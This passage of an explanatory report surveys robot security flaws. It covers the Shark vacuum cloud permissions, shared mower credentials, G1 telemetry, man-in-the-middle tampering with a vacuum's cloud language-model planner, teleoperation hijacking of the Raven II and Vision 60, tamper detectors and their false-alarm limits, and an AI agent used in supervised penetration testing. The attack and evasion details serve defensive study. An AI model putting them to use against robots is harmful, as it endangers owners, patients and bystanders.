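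To estimate how many vacuums were at risk, tokay0 watched one AWS region for 24 hours. He saw more than 10.5 million messages and 1,517,605 serial numbers. Of these devices, 673,816 (44%) sent a reply associated with the command feature, which suggests they had the program that runs commands. He didn't try to take over any of them, so the count doesn't show that the attack would have worked on each one. CyberInsider's statement that they "appeared vulnerable" is therefore a little too strong. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) is more careful and says that he observed the devices communicating.

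The count also doesn't show how many certificates had excessive permissions, which tokay0 considered even harder to estimate. He found stricter permissions on another Shark vacuum with older firmware, so the mistake probably didn't affect every certificate. But an attacker needs only one certificate with excessive permissions, and could use it to send commands even to vacuums whose own certificates are correctly restricted.

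The worldwide number could be higher, since the count covers only one region. Modern Robotics & A.I. points out that the research doesn't list the countries whose vacuums were counted.

tokay0 reported the flaw to SharkNinja, the manufacturer, on March 1, 2026. SharkNinja acknowledged the report on March 12 and later promised to finish its work by July 10, but missed that date. On July 13 he published his write-up, *No Shark is Safe*, without the attack code. SharkNinja fixed the flaw on July 20, according to Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*. It had taken more than four months to act on a private report and then one week to act on a public one.

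The fix didn't require owners to install anything, because a manufacturer can replace a broad policy with a narrower one in its own AWS account. This makes the delay harder to excuse than a slow firmware update, although SharkNinja would still have had to check that the new policy didn't disconnect working vacuums. The new policy stops one vacuum from commanding another but doesn't remove the program that runs commands from the cloud. Unless SharkNinja has also changed that program, someone who broke into the company's servers could still use it. Vacuum Wars reports no public evidence of attacks on customers.

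Edwin Shuttleworth, a penetration tester whom Rogerson interviewed, says each weakness might have seemed limited by itself. A tester who examined only the vacuum would have found a way to take over a device already on the workbench. The broad policy extended that control to other people's vacuums. In *Hack one Shark vacuum & control millions of them*, it4sec recommends tokay0's write-up as an example of why hardware security matters for more than one device.

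### Lawnmowers with shared credentials

Unlike Shark's vacuums, which had certificates that identified them, Hookii's lawnmowers all logged in to their broker with the same credentials, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported in March 2026. They used CAI, an AI agent for security testing, under human supervision. CAI gained root access to one mower over the local network through a debug service that required no password, and found the shared credentials in a file.

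The broker's administrator account also still had its default password. With this access, CAI listed 267 connected mowers and confirmed that it could publish commands to any of them. The human operators stepped in for safety reasons when tests reached manufacturers' cloud systems. The paper describes no test in which someone else's mower moved, so the result does not show how the mowers would respond to an attacker's commands.

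Shared credentials are harder to fix than an overly broad access policy. If every mower logs in under the same identity, the broker can't restrict each one to its own topics. Hookii would first have to give every mower its own credentials, which means changing the mowers as well as the server. If it only changed the shared password, all the mowers would lose their connection until they received the new one.

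Andreas Makris, who had earlier exposed the flaws in Unitree's robots, found that all of Yarbo's yard robots had the same root password and weakly protected MQTT messages. According to Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026), access to one robot effectively gave access to the worldwide fleet. OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026) reports that Makris controlled a mower in the United States from Germany and nearly ran over an editor of The Verge with it.

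TechSpot reports that Makris could restart a mower even while its owner was using the emergency shutdown. Owners couldn't permanently change the default password, because the next firmware update restored it.

Unitree's servers were better protected than Hookii's in at least one respect. When Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre ran CAI on a G1, the servers rejected CAI's attempt to log in anonymously. CAI also prepared a login with the robot's own certificate, but the researchers did not try it, for ethical reasons. Their work therefore doesn't show whether one G1's certificate could give access to other robots, as one robot's certificate could in the Shark case.

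### What telemetry contains

Telemetry raises a different problem because the manufacturer receives the data by design, without a break-in. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre could read the G1's telemetry because they captured it inside the robot, where its software passes messages on for encryption.

They recorded for ten minutes on September 9, 2025. Each of the robot's five-minute status reports was 4.5 to 4.6 kilobytes. The reports also included the torque and temperature of every joint, the robot's tilt, processor load, memory use, and which services, such as voice and perception, were switched on.

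At this rate, a G1 would send 288 reports a day, totaling about 1.3 megabytes. The paper's data rate for the second connection (0.39 megabits per second) is far too high for these reports to explain, as is the figure for the main server discussed earlier.

The evidence for the paper's description of the G1 as a surveillance device is stronger for some parts than for others.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
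| The G1 sends status reports to outside servers | Measured, with the contents of the reports |
| Its microphones, cameras and LiDAR produce continuous data | Observed on the robot's internal network, which doesn't show that the data leaves the robot |
| It can stream video to the cloud | Inferred from streaming software on the robot |
| It secretly watches or listens to people for someone else | Inferred from its capabilities and the lack of notice; the researchers say they could not confirm it |

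Much of the measured data would be useful for maintenance. For example, an engineer could use the joint temperatures and torques to find a failing motor. The same reports would reveal when people use the robot and perhaps how hard it is working. A legitimate purpose wouldn't explain the missing notice and opt-out. The paper says its findings went to Unitree before publication, but it includes no reply from the company.

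The Hookii mower also sent its telemetry without encryption, transmitting its GPS position every 30 seconds and operating data every 5 seconds, so anyone on the network path could read the data and track the mower. One recorded session totalled only 566,669 bytes, but even a small amount of data can reveal a robot's exact location.

The mower also stored 456 megabytes of 3D maps of the property locally, though this doesn't show that it uploaded them. On the broker, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found an outside client that had downloaded about 725 megabytes over 49 days. They don't identify the client, which could have been one of Hookii's own services.

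### Altered answers from a cloud model

Some robots also rely on the cloud for planning. They send a description of their surroundings to a large language model, which replies with a plan or a command. Gong and colleagues summarise *From prompts to motors* (Shaikh, Varol and Virkki, 2025), which studied a man-in-the-middle attack on a vacuum robot of this kind. An attacker between the robot and its cloud model could remove obstacles from the description, replace a safe answer with an unsafe motor command, or give the user false feedback, all without changing the model or the robot's controller.

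Suppose there is an obstacle in front of the vacuum, and the model reliably outputs "stop" when the description includes an obstacle and "continue" when it doesn't.

| Situation | Description the model receives | Model's answer | Command the robot receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Obstacle ahead | Stop | Stop |
| Attacker alters the answer | Obstacle ahead | Stop | Continue |
| Attacker alters the description | Path clear | Continue | Continue |

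The model responds correctly to the description it receives in all three situations. It could answer a thousand test descriptions correctly and still send the vacuum into the obstacle whenever the attacker chose. Gong and colleagues describe the wider problem as a poor understanding of the risks that arise when individually trustworthy components work together.

The model provider's records would look normal too. An investigator could discover an altered answer only by comparing those records with the commands the robot received. Discovering an altered description would also require a record of what the robot originally sent.

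Testing the model more thoroughly would help with only some altered descriptions. The model may ignore hidden instructions that an attacker inserts, and red-teaming can measure how often it does. But if the attacker just deletes the obstacle, the description looks ordinary and contains no hidden instructions for the model to ignore.

The robot's own software may not catch the change either. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation module that converts the model's output into hardware instructions. Unless this module checks where the text came from, it will convert the attacker's "continue" just as it would the model's.

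Nagaraja and colleagues point out that the robot's requests to the model can also reveal the session's history to anyone who reads them.

An encrypted connection prevents most of these attacks if the robot checks the server's certificate. Without that check, an attacker can pose as the server and decrypt everything the robot sends. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre found that the G1's chatbot service skipped this check, but they describe no attack that exploited this. The check doesn't help if the attacker has taken over the cloud service, because the false answers then come from the genuine server.

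## Hijacking of teleoperation

In teleoperation, an operator controls a robot from a distance. A link carries the operator's commands to the robot and brings back video, status reports and sometimes force feedback, which lets the operator feel what the robot touches. As with the vacuum robot and its cloud model, someone who changes the messages in transit can make the robot do the wrong thing even when the operator makes the right decision.

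Teleoperation hijacking means interfering with the link between operator and robot, or with the computers at either end, so that the robot no longer does what the operator intends. It takes several forms, which an attacker can combine.

| Form | What the attacker does | What the operator may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over a session | Sends commands that the robot follows instead of the operator's | The robot stops responding to the controls |
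| Joining a session unseen | Watches the video or sends commands while the operator stays connected | Possibly nothing |
| Altering commands | Changes the operator's commands before they reach the motors | Movements that don't match the controls |
| Altering feedback | Changes the video, forces or status reports | Nothing, if the false data is plausible |
| Delaying or cutting the link | Holds back or blocks messages | Late or jerky movement, or a frozen picture |

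Some researchers use "hijacking" only for the first form. *To Make a Robot Secure* (Bonaci, Herron and colleagues, 2015) calls altered commands "intention modification". It calls altered feedback "intention manipulation" because false feedback leads a surgeon to choose the harmful movement.

### Why delay alone can make control unstable

The operator and the robot form a loop. The operator looks at the picture, moves the controls, and looks again to see the result. If the picture is late, the operator may correct an error that no longer exists.

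Suppose a gripper is 10 centimetres to the right of a cup. At each step, the operator moves the gripper to correct exactly the error shown on the screen. The table shows the gripper's true distance from the cup. Negative numbers mean it is to the left of the cup.

| Step | Current picture | Picture one step old | Picture two steps old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
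| 2 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 3 | 0 | −10 | −20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

A delay of one step makes the gripper swing from side to side indefinitely, and a delay of two steps makes the swings grow. This happens even though nobody has altered a command and every correction would be right if the picture were current. With a one-step delay, an operator can steady the gripper by correcting only half the visible error each time, but the task then takes longer.

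The same limit applies to continuous movement. If the operator reduces an error e at a rate proportional to its size, and the picture is T seconds old, then

de/dt = −k e(t − T),

and the error dies away only if kT is less than π/2, or about 1.57. For an operator with a k of 4 per second, the limit is a delay of about 0.39 seconds.

Force feedback adds another problem. When a robot's arm presses against a wall, the operator should feel resistance. If the force arrives late, the operator may already be pulling back, so the force pushes the hand in the direction it is moving and adds energy to the loop. Passivity-based control prevents this by keeping an energy account:

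∫ f·v dt ≥ −E₀.

Here f is force, v is velocity and E₀ is the energy stored at the start. The system may never give out more energy than it has taken in plus E₀. When the energy balance runs low, the controller adds damping, which may feel sluggish to operators. An attacker can tamper with this balance. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* cites work by Munteanu and colleagues in which false energy values made the robot's side behave as if it had energy to spare, and its motion became unstable.

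### Raven II: attacks on the network link

Bonaci and colleagues tested several of these attacks on the Raven II, a research robot with two surgical arms, then in use at 12 universities. They put a computer on the network between the surgeon's console and the robot. Twenty volunteers, all engineering students, used the robot to move three rubber blocks across a pegboard, a simplified version of a standard exercise for surgeons.

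The robot tolerated lost messages fairly well because the console sends about 1,000 a second, so the next one arrives almost immediately. When the researchers randomly dropped 55% of messages, the robot still worked, but grasping became difficult. When they dropped 90%, the robot was almost unusable.

Delay had a larger effect. The researchers delayed both the commands and the feedback by varying amounts and published three participants' times. The table shows some of these times in seconds.

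| Delay (milliseconds) | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 33 | 65 | 46 |
| Around 100 | 100 | 100 | 137 | 112 |
| 100–250 | 520 | 87 | 555 | 387 |
| 100–500 | 361 | 154 | 350 | 288 |
| 300–700 | 632 | 745 | 229 | 535 |

Bonaci and colleagues say that delay made the task take five times as long on average, but across all six delays they list for three people, the average is closer to seven times. They also suggest that the 100–250 millisecond delay was the most disruptive, and most of the ten participants who rated the tasks found it the hardest. But the 300–700 millisecond delay produced a longer average time, and the ratings did not differ significantly between types of delay. The experiment is good evidence that delay hinders operators, but it does little to show which pattern of delay is worst.

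People coped better with altered commands. Five participants worked while the attacking computer changed the direction or size of their movements, changed the grip, or swapped the two arms. They adjusted within about 1.5 seconds and all finished the task, although some dropped blocks or triggered an emergency stop. In surgery, 1.5 seconds of wrong movement could still injure a patient.

The researchers took over the Raven II with a single message. The robot accepted correctly formatted commands from any computer and ignored any that seemed older than the last one it had received. After the researchers sent a command that seemed newer than the surgeon's, the robot followed the attacking computer and discarded the surgeon's commands as out of date.

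An attacker could also use a safety function to make the operation impossible. The robot's software stops both arms if a command would move them too fast or into a forbidden area. An attacker who repeatedly sent such a command could keep the robot stopped, even with the safety function working as designed.

### Raven II: commands altered after the safety check

*Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2016) assumes that the attacker has already got into the hospital's network and can run a program on the robot's control computer. A secure network link would not have prevented this attack.

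Every millisecond, the Raven II's software calculates a command for each motor, checks it against fixed limits and sends it to an electronic interface board, which doesn't check it again. The researchers' program changed commands after the check but before they reached the board. It acted only when the surgeon's foot pedal was down, because the brakes hold the arms at other times. Changing a command took about 2 microseconds, too little to disturb the robot's timing.

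On the real robot, the arms jumped a few millimetres within a few milliseconds and then went into an emergency stop. In a few cases the jump broke the robot's cables. In simulations, small errors lasting only 2 to 4 milliseconds had little effect because the controller corrected them in the next cycles, so an attacker had to use larger errors or sustain them for longer. In the notation used earlier for policy tests, this attack changes h, so it would work equally well on a robot with a learned policy.

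Alemzadeh and colleagues also built a detector that uses a model of the robot's motors and arms to predict the effect of each command. If a command would make the tool jump more than about 1 millimetre, the detector raises an alarm before the command reaches the motors. They compared the detector with the robot's own checks in more than 3,000 simulated runs.

| Attack and method | Harmful runs detected | False alarms | Overall accuracy |
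|---|---|---|---|
| Altered operator input, robot's own checks | 53.3% | 7.7% | 84.6% |
| Altered operator input, new detector | 89.8% | 12.4% | 88.0% |
| Altered motor commands, robot's own checks | 81.0% | 4.6% | 90.7% |
| Altered motor commands, new detector | 99.8% | 11.8% | 92.0% |

The detector catches many more attacks than the existing checks, and does so earlier. But it also raises more false alarms, so the average accuracy the paper reports is 90%, only slightly above the existing checks' 88%. In an operating theatre, each false alarm could stop a robot that is working properly in the middle of a procedure.

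False alarms remain the main difficulty ten years later. In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest tampering a monitor could detect. They added false values to recordings from a real Raven II and fed them to a neural network in 227-millisecond windows. The network could detect a sudden false reading equivalent to 0.14 millimetres at the tool's tip, but a change spread across the window had to reach 1.3 millimetres, more than the 1 millimetre they take as the clinical limit.

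These figures describe how well the monitor ranks windows. At the detection limit, a tampered window scores higher than a clean one 90% of the time. A working monitor also needs a threshold for sounding the alarm. It makes about 15,850 decisions an hour, so even a 0.1% false-alarm rate would mean about 16 false alarms an hour. With a fixed limit on false alarms, Zhang and colleagues found no level at which the monitor could reliably detect any of their three types of false reading.

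### False pictures and false forces

Altering a robot's feedback is harder than altering its commands, because the robot sends back much more data than it receives. Altered feedback can also be harder to notice. Bonaci and colleagues expected such attacks to be subtle, but in the experiments they describe, they delayed the feedback without falsifying it.

An attacker could replay old video while the robot moves, remove an obstacle from the picture, or display a false battery warning to make the operator hurry. More advanced attacks change commands and feedback together, like the firmware in the earlier example, which tripled a joint's speed while reporting the requested speed. An attacker on the link could do this without altering the robot's software. The quadruped survey describes work by Kwon and Ueda, who derived conditions under which changes of this general kind can't be detected from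 the data and tested them over a link between the United States and Japan.

An attacker could impair an operator who wears a virtual-reality headset by delaying the picture, without sending the robot false commands. Guidance for military headsets recommends a delay of less than 20 milliseconds between a head movement and the matching change in the picture. Longer or irregular delays can cause nausea and disorientation, which may last for hours. The evidence comes from laboratory studies of headset users, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would make a robot operator lose control.

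### The Ghost Robotics Vision 60

The Raven II is a research platform, but similar weaknesses exist in commercial robots. Researchers have reported six flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that US and allied forces use for perimeter security and reconnaissance. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), published in October, covers three flaws in version 0.27.2 of the robot, and INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), published in July, covers three in version 5.5.0 of its control app.

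| Flaw | Score (of 10) | Weakness | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-41108 | 9.2 | The control link has no encryption or authentication | Impersonate the operator's tablet and take full control |
| CVE-2025-41109 | 8.7 | The robot's physical ports require no login | Plug in a wireless access point and join the internal network |
| CVE-2025-41110 | 7.0 | The control app contains Wi-Fi and remote-login credentials | Log in, read the robot's data and take full control |
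| CVE-2026-12989 | 8.7 | The administration page requires no login | View the cameras, move the robot, manage its sensors and trigger its emergency stop |
| CVE-2026-12990 | 7.7 | The robot accepts several sessions without checking them properly | Join unnoticed, watch the video and control some functions |
| CVE-2026-12991 | 8.7 | Nothing protects messages from alteration | Disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control |

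The first flaw has the highest score partly because the robot can also use a mobile network, so an attacker may not need to be nearby. The 2026 flaws require access to the robot's local network. INCIBE may have swapped the ratings of the second and third flaws. It classifies the open ports as built-in credentials that an attacker can exploit from the same network, and the credentials in the app as a flaw that requires physical access.

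The two advisories cover four of the five forms of hijacking: takeover, unseen access, altered messages and a cut link. Lockout is particularly serious because an operator who sees the robot behaving strangely would normally try to take back control. The emergency-stop flaw lets an attacker halt the robot whenever they choose, but INCIBE doesn't say that the attacker can also prevent others from stopping it.

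Sources disagree about whether a fix exists. vuln.today's *Vision 60*, a page that tracks vulnerabilities, marks all three 2026 flaws as patched and says of the unseen-session flaw that "a vendor patch is available". INCIBE lists no reported solution for any of the six. The disagreement probably comes from a "patch" tag, which a tracker that reads tags automatically would report as a fix. In the public record of the lockout flaw, INCIBE applied that tag to the link to its own advisory, although the same record says "No solution has been reported at this time." The record of the emergency-stop flaw has the same contradiction.

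OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026), another tracker, stated on August 3, 2026 that Ghost Robotics had released no update, but the note is machine-generated and adds little to INCIBE's statement. Together they suggest that no public fix was known by early August 2026, although the company could have given one privately to military customers. The public records list no known attacks using the 2026 flaws.

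### Speed, energy and balance in legged robots

The quadruped survey calculates how much energy such a robot carries. A 50-kilogram robot moving at 3 metres per second has a kinetic energy of

½ × 50 × 3² = 225 joules,

about the same as a 15-kilogram weight dropped from 1.5 metres. Energy rises with the square of speed, so halving the speed to 1.5 metres per second reduces it to about 56 joules. During a delay of 50 milliseconds, the faster robot travels 15 centimetres before it can respond to a new command. A 500-millisecond delay means 1.5 metres, which could take it past the point where the operator wanted it to stop.

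The survey also says that a 50-millisecond delay can make a four-legged robot miss a step on stairs and fall, but elsewhere it describes delays of 50 to 200 milliseconds as acceptable for handheld control. These statements can both be true because the effect depends on where the delay occurs. Most four-legged robots balance using an onboard computer, and the operator chooses only the direction and speed. If a command arrives late, the robot turns late but keeps its balance. A delay inside the balance controller is much more dangerous, as with the small humanoid that fell over. A controller that runs at 100 to 1,000 updates a second misses 5 to 50 updates during a 50-millisecond delay.

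Much of the survey's evidence comes from related fields such as cars and drones. The survey places 74 sources in that group and only 15 in the group with tests on four-legged robots.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| A robot can carry 225 joules | Calculation |
| Passivity-based control keeps teleoperation stable with delays of up to 500 milliseconds | Test on a real four-legged robot, without an attacker |
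| Small, carefully chosen commands and disturbances can make a learned walking controller fail | Tests of controllers for four-legged robots |
| A 50-millisecond delay can cause a fall on stairs | The author's reasoning about balance |
| An emergency stop in mid-stride can cause a fall | The author's reasoning about balance |
| False LiDAR signals succeed in 75–92% of attempts | Tests on systems for cars |
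| Delays over 500 milliseconds make precise manipulation unfeasible | Teleoperation research, partly on other robots |

The last claim doesn't always hold. All three participants in Bonaci's study finished the block task with delays of 400 to 600 milliseconds, although they took 4 to 19 times as long as they did without a delay.

### What encryption can and cannot protect

Encryption and authentication would have stopped the simplest attacks on both robots. When Bonaci and colleagues encrypted the Raven II's messages on an ordinary computer, memory use rose by about 3 megabytes and processor load did not noticeably increase. They expected encryption to slow the video too much but did not test this. According to the quadruped survey, current methods typically add 1 to 3 milliseconds per message. Boston Dynamics already encrypts and authenticates the connection to its four-legged Spot.

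Setting up a secure connection takes about 100 to 150 milliseconds. A robot that loses its link on a staircase shouldn't have to repeat the whole process. The two sides can keep enough information from the old session to resume it in less than 10 milliseconds.

Ordinary encryption protects a message only in transit. The computer that calculates the robot's next movement has to decrypt it first, and malware there can read or change it. Encrypted control is designed to avoid this decryption by using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on numbers it cannot read. Takanashi and colleagues, whose work the survey summarises, used it for two-way control with force feedback, and the operator's device and the robot still moved together.

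An attacker may be able to change an encrypted number without reading it, using the same property that lets a computer double it, so the system also needs a way to detect unauthorised changes. Encrypted control would not have stopped the malware on the Raven II, because it changed the final motor commands, which must be decrypted before the motors can use them.

Encryption cannot guarantee that a message arrives on time, because an attacker can jam the radio or hold back encrypted messages without decrypting them.

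### Human takeover when a policy fails

The operator link also matters for robots that normally run on a learned policy, because a person is often the fallback when the policy fails. That person may give the robot information or control it directly. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, said in 2024 that a car in a confusing situation can request information from a remote employee while its own software stays in control of the driving. 1X described direct control when it opened orders for its home humanoid NEO in October 2025, saying that owners could have an employee guide the robot remotely through chores it had not yet learned.

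An attacker who hijacks a link used to advise a car can give bad advice, which the car may still reject if it detects an obstacle. Hijacking a direct-control link lets the attacker move the robot's arms. Direct control has to override the policy to be useful, so a better policy gives no protection against this attack. Recordings of direct-control sessions also often become training data, which creates the separate poisoning risk described earlier.

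Blocking the link can also do harm. Suppose a robot's policy fails in 1 of 100 tasks, and a remote operator resolves 95% of the failures. In 10,000 tasks, the policy fails 100 times and 5 failures remain unresolved. If an attacker blocks the link, all 100 remain unresolved, 20 times as many, although the policy is no worse than before. The attacker could do more damage by also causing the failure, for example by placing an object where red-teaming has shown the policy mishandles it, and then jamming the link before the operator can help.

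A surgeon who teleoperates a robot can see an unexpected movement even if the automatic monitor misses it, but this check is lost when nobody is watching. Zhang and colleagues point out that an autonomous robot acts directly on its sensor data, so a false joint reading can make it move to correct an error that doesn't exist. Their recordings all come from teleoperated sessions, so they have not yet tested this on autonomous robots.

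### What a robot should do when the link fails

A robot needs a planned response to a lost link, whether the cause is an attack or poor reception. A robot that keeps its last speed of 3 metres per second will travel 6 metres in the 2 seconds that an ordinary backup connection may take to start. The quadruped survey recommends switching to a backup within 200 milliseconds, ideally by sending messages over several links at once, but found no test of this on a four-legged robot.

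A wheeled robot can usually brake and a drone can often hover, but a walking robot may have one foot in the air and need its motors to stay upright. If an emergency stop cuts power to the motors on a staircase, a 50-kilogram robot could fall on someone below. It would usually be safer for the robot to finish the step, put all four feet down and lower its body, using only its own computer. That takes time and space, so a person in the robot's path may still need it to stop at once.

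The brakes on the Raven II surgical robot hold the main joints of its arms when the power fails, which prevents sudden movement. But a motionless instrument inside a patient can still cause harm if the patient moves, and the surgeon can't use the robot to control bleeding while it is stopped. The team in the room needs a way to remove the instruments by hand and continue the operation without the robot.

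The response also has to work when the learned policy has failed. A robot may hand control to an operator when the policy's confidence is low, and return control to the policy when the operator's link drops. If the policy and the link fail together, neither fallback helps. The robot then needs a simpler behaviour that depends on neither, such as sitting down, and ideally a safety controller that an attacker on the link cannot reach.

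## How common and how serious the flaws are

A published flaw shows that a robot has a weakness, but not that anyone has used it to cause harm. Most public evidence on robot security is of flaws and researchers' demonstrations. There is much less evidence of malicious attacks, and even less of injuries.

| Event | What would establish it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed flaw | An advisory or paper describes the weakness | The Hypershell exoskeleton accepts unsigned firmware |
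| Demonstrated exploit | Someone uses the flaw on a real robot with the owner's consent | A researcher takes over a second Shark vacuum that he bought |
| Attack in the wild | Someone uses a weakness against an owner who has not agreed | Strangers take over Ecovacs vacuums in US homes |
| Injury from an attack | Someone is hurt, and investigators trace the cause to an attacker | IOActive cites a factory death, but it was an accident |

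### Attacks on robots in use

In May 2024, strangers took control of Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in several US cities and shouted racist abuse through their speakers, ABC News in Australia reported that October. Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other services. If that is right, the attackers got in through customers' accounts and didn't need to alter any software on the vacuums.

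Attackers also have ready-made exploits for some robot software. Radical Notion's tracking page, *openrobotics Vulnerabilities*, lists 34 flaws since 2020 in products from Open Robotics, the organisation that long maintained ROS. Of these, 22 have public exploits, but none is in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

Absence from that catalogue is weak evidence that nobody has attacked these systems. An owner has to notice that something went wrong, recognise it as an attack and report it. A ROS 2 robot may not record who sent a command, so its owner could easily mistake a forged command for a malfunction.

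The 1% figure in Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) isn't specific to robots, so it gives only a rough idea of how few robot flaws attackers use. The article also reports a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI currently helps people find flaws more than it helps them attack. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) forecasts that attackers will target the credentials, cloud services and update channels that control robots.

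IOActive cites the case of a woman who died when an industrial robot restarted at the Ajin USA plant in Alabama, and argues that a deliberate attack could have the same result. That is plausible, since the robot's force doesn't depend on who caused the movement, but IOActive gives no case in which an attacker injured someone.

### The December 2026 database

On December 2, 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a public database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which uses data up to November 16.

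| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attackable over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robot flaws attackable over a network with no login or user action | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaws with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaws judged able to have serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

The 79% in the first row covers drones and AI software as well as robots, so the share of robot flaws open to remote attack may be different. Only 8 of the 1,134 records describe attacks that require touching the hardware. That count may understate how useful physical access is to an attacker, since the remote attack on Shark's vacuums began with taking one apart.

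The percentages are also shares of records, not of robots. A flaw in hundreds of thousands of vacuums may have one record, while ten flaws in a rare laboratory robot have ten. Nobody can work out from the database what share of robots in use is vulnerable, because that would require a representative sample of robots, including those in which researchers found no flaws.

The other 128 robot flaws have no confirmed fix, but manufacturers may have repaired some of them without announcing it. The figure for fixes may therefore be too low. The comparable figure for AI software is 90%, but much of that software is open source, so outsiders can see the repairs for themselves.

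Researchers also tend to study robots that they can afford and take apart, and serious remote flaws get more attention than minor ones. Some flaws never reach the official list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each flaw a number. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019) argues that existing databases gave too little detail about robot flaws and were somewhat biased, and it presents a separate database. Alias Robotics, the security company that launched it, says in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* that the database lists weaknesses as well as vulnerabilities. A count of robot flaws therefore depends partly on which robots researchers study and what the database accepts.

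The amount of searching for flaws also changes. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that monthly CVE disclosures doubled in 2026, and that half of the flaws AI discovered let an attacker run code remotely. Reported robot flaws could therefore rise because of better tools, even if robots were no less secure than before.

The Robotic Hacking Community made the safety judgements itself and stresses that the 81 flaws are not proven attacks. The security firm VicOne helped build the database. In the description of its robot-hacking event on CTFtime's *robotichackingcommunity*, the group also credits the researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7 as organisers. VicOne says it supports the community, which it describes as a "vendor-neutral program".

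VicOne's *AI Robot Cybersecurity for Unbreakable Reliability* advertises scanning software for robot makers and monitoring for robot operators. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the firm also handles reports of robot flaws as an organisation authorised to issue CVE numbers. This work gives VicOne useful expertise and a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. This commercial interest matters most for the 81 safety judgements, because outsiders can check more easily whether a flaw requires a login than whether it could hurt someone.

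### Three robots and 38 flaws

In March 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported 38 flaws in three consumer robots: 9 in the Hookii lawnmower, 12 in the Hypershell exoskeleton and 17 in the HOBOT window cleaner. They rated 16 critical, 14 high, 6 medium and 2 low. They chose not to request CVE numbers because they think the CVE system does little to get products repaired, so the flaws won't appear in the official list unless someone else submits them.

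CAI, their AI agent, received only each robot's product name and access to it. It looked for network and radio connections, tested them for weaknesses and wrote programs to exploit what it found. Human operators guided the work, but the account of the method doesn't include how often they intervened. The description of CAI's role also varies, from having "autonomously discovered" the flaws to having "helped identify" them.

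The evidence for some flaws is weaker than for others. The researchers inferred two of the exoskeleton's flaws from its app's code and had no working exploit for either. One of these might reverse a motor setting, which would be serious for the wearer. The researchers also saw the window cleaner's cloud service leak a different company's data once, but could not reproduce the leak.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude from these results that attacking robots no longer requires robotics expertise, because anyone with a modern AI system can do it. The best evidence for this is the range of CAI's work, which covered Bluetooth, cloud messaging, firmware and phone apps and would often take several specialists. The assessments took about 7 hours in total, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts.

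But security researchers guided CAI, and the study didn't test whether beginners could do the same with or without it. Three robots are also a small sample, and the researchers say their timings are not controlled measurements.

The time saved is also smaller than some of their language suggests. They write that finding the 38 flaws would once have required "months of specialized security research", but they estimate that experts would need 33 hours. An independent, human-led team assessed the exoskeleton in about 5 hours and got similar results. On these figures, CAI made the work almost five times faster, which is valuable but much less than a reduction from months to hours.

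Many of the flaws were easy to find even without AI. The mower's debug service required no password, and its broker used a default password. A person with ordinary network-security skills could have found both flaws without knowing how a robot works. This suggests that finding flaws in these products already took little expertise, so they are a poor test of whether AI has removed the need for it.

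Evidence from outside robotics shows that AI has made flaws easier to find, even if the three-robot study doesn't show that expertise has become unnecessary. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known historical bugs when researchers simply pointed them at the code. The models also found more than a hundred new errors in one part of the Linux kernel, and many robots run Linux.

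Commercial interests affect this study as well. Most of its authors work at Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that develops CAI and sells a protection system for robots, and the paper recommends developing such systems further. One author works at IOActive, which offers security assessments of robots. The technical findings don't depend on these interests, but readers should give more weight to a missing password check, which others can confirm, than to a prediction about the industry.

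### IOActive in 2017 and 2026

IOActive compares the three-robot study with its own 2017 research and concludes that the types of flaw are identical. Both times, researchers found network services without authentication, unencrypted communication and unsigned firmware.

| | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | More than a dozen, including humanoids and industrial arms | A lawnmower, an exoskeleton and a window cleaner |
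| Flaws | Nearly 50 | 38 |
| Method | Work by human researchers | AI agent with human operators |
| Manufacturers' response | Four of six replied; two promised fixes that they never delivered | The researchers contacted all three; Hypershell declined to take reports |

Some manufacturers still make mistakes that researchers publicised nine years earlier, but we can't tell from this comparison whether robots in general have become more or less secure. The newer study found about 13 flaws per robot and the 2017 study found roughly 4, but they tested different robots, used different methods and probably counted flaws differently.

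IOActive also concludes that the industry's relationship with security researchers has not materially improved. Hypershell, for example, replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". Unitree's record is more mixed, since it responded much better in 2026 than in 2025.

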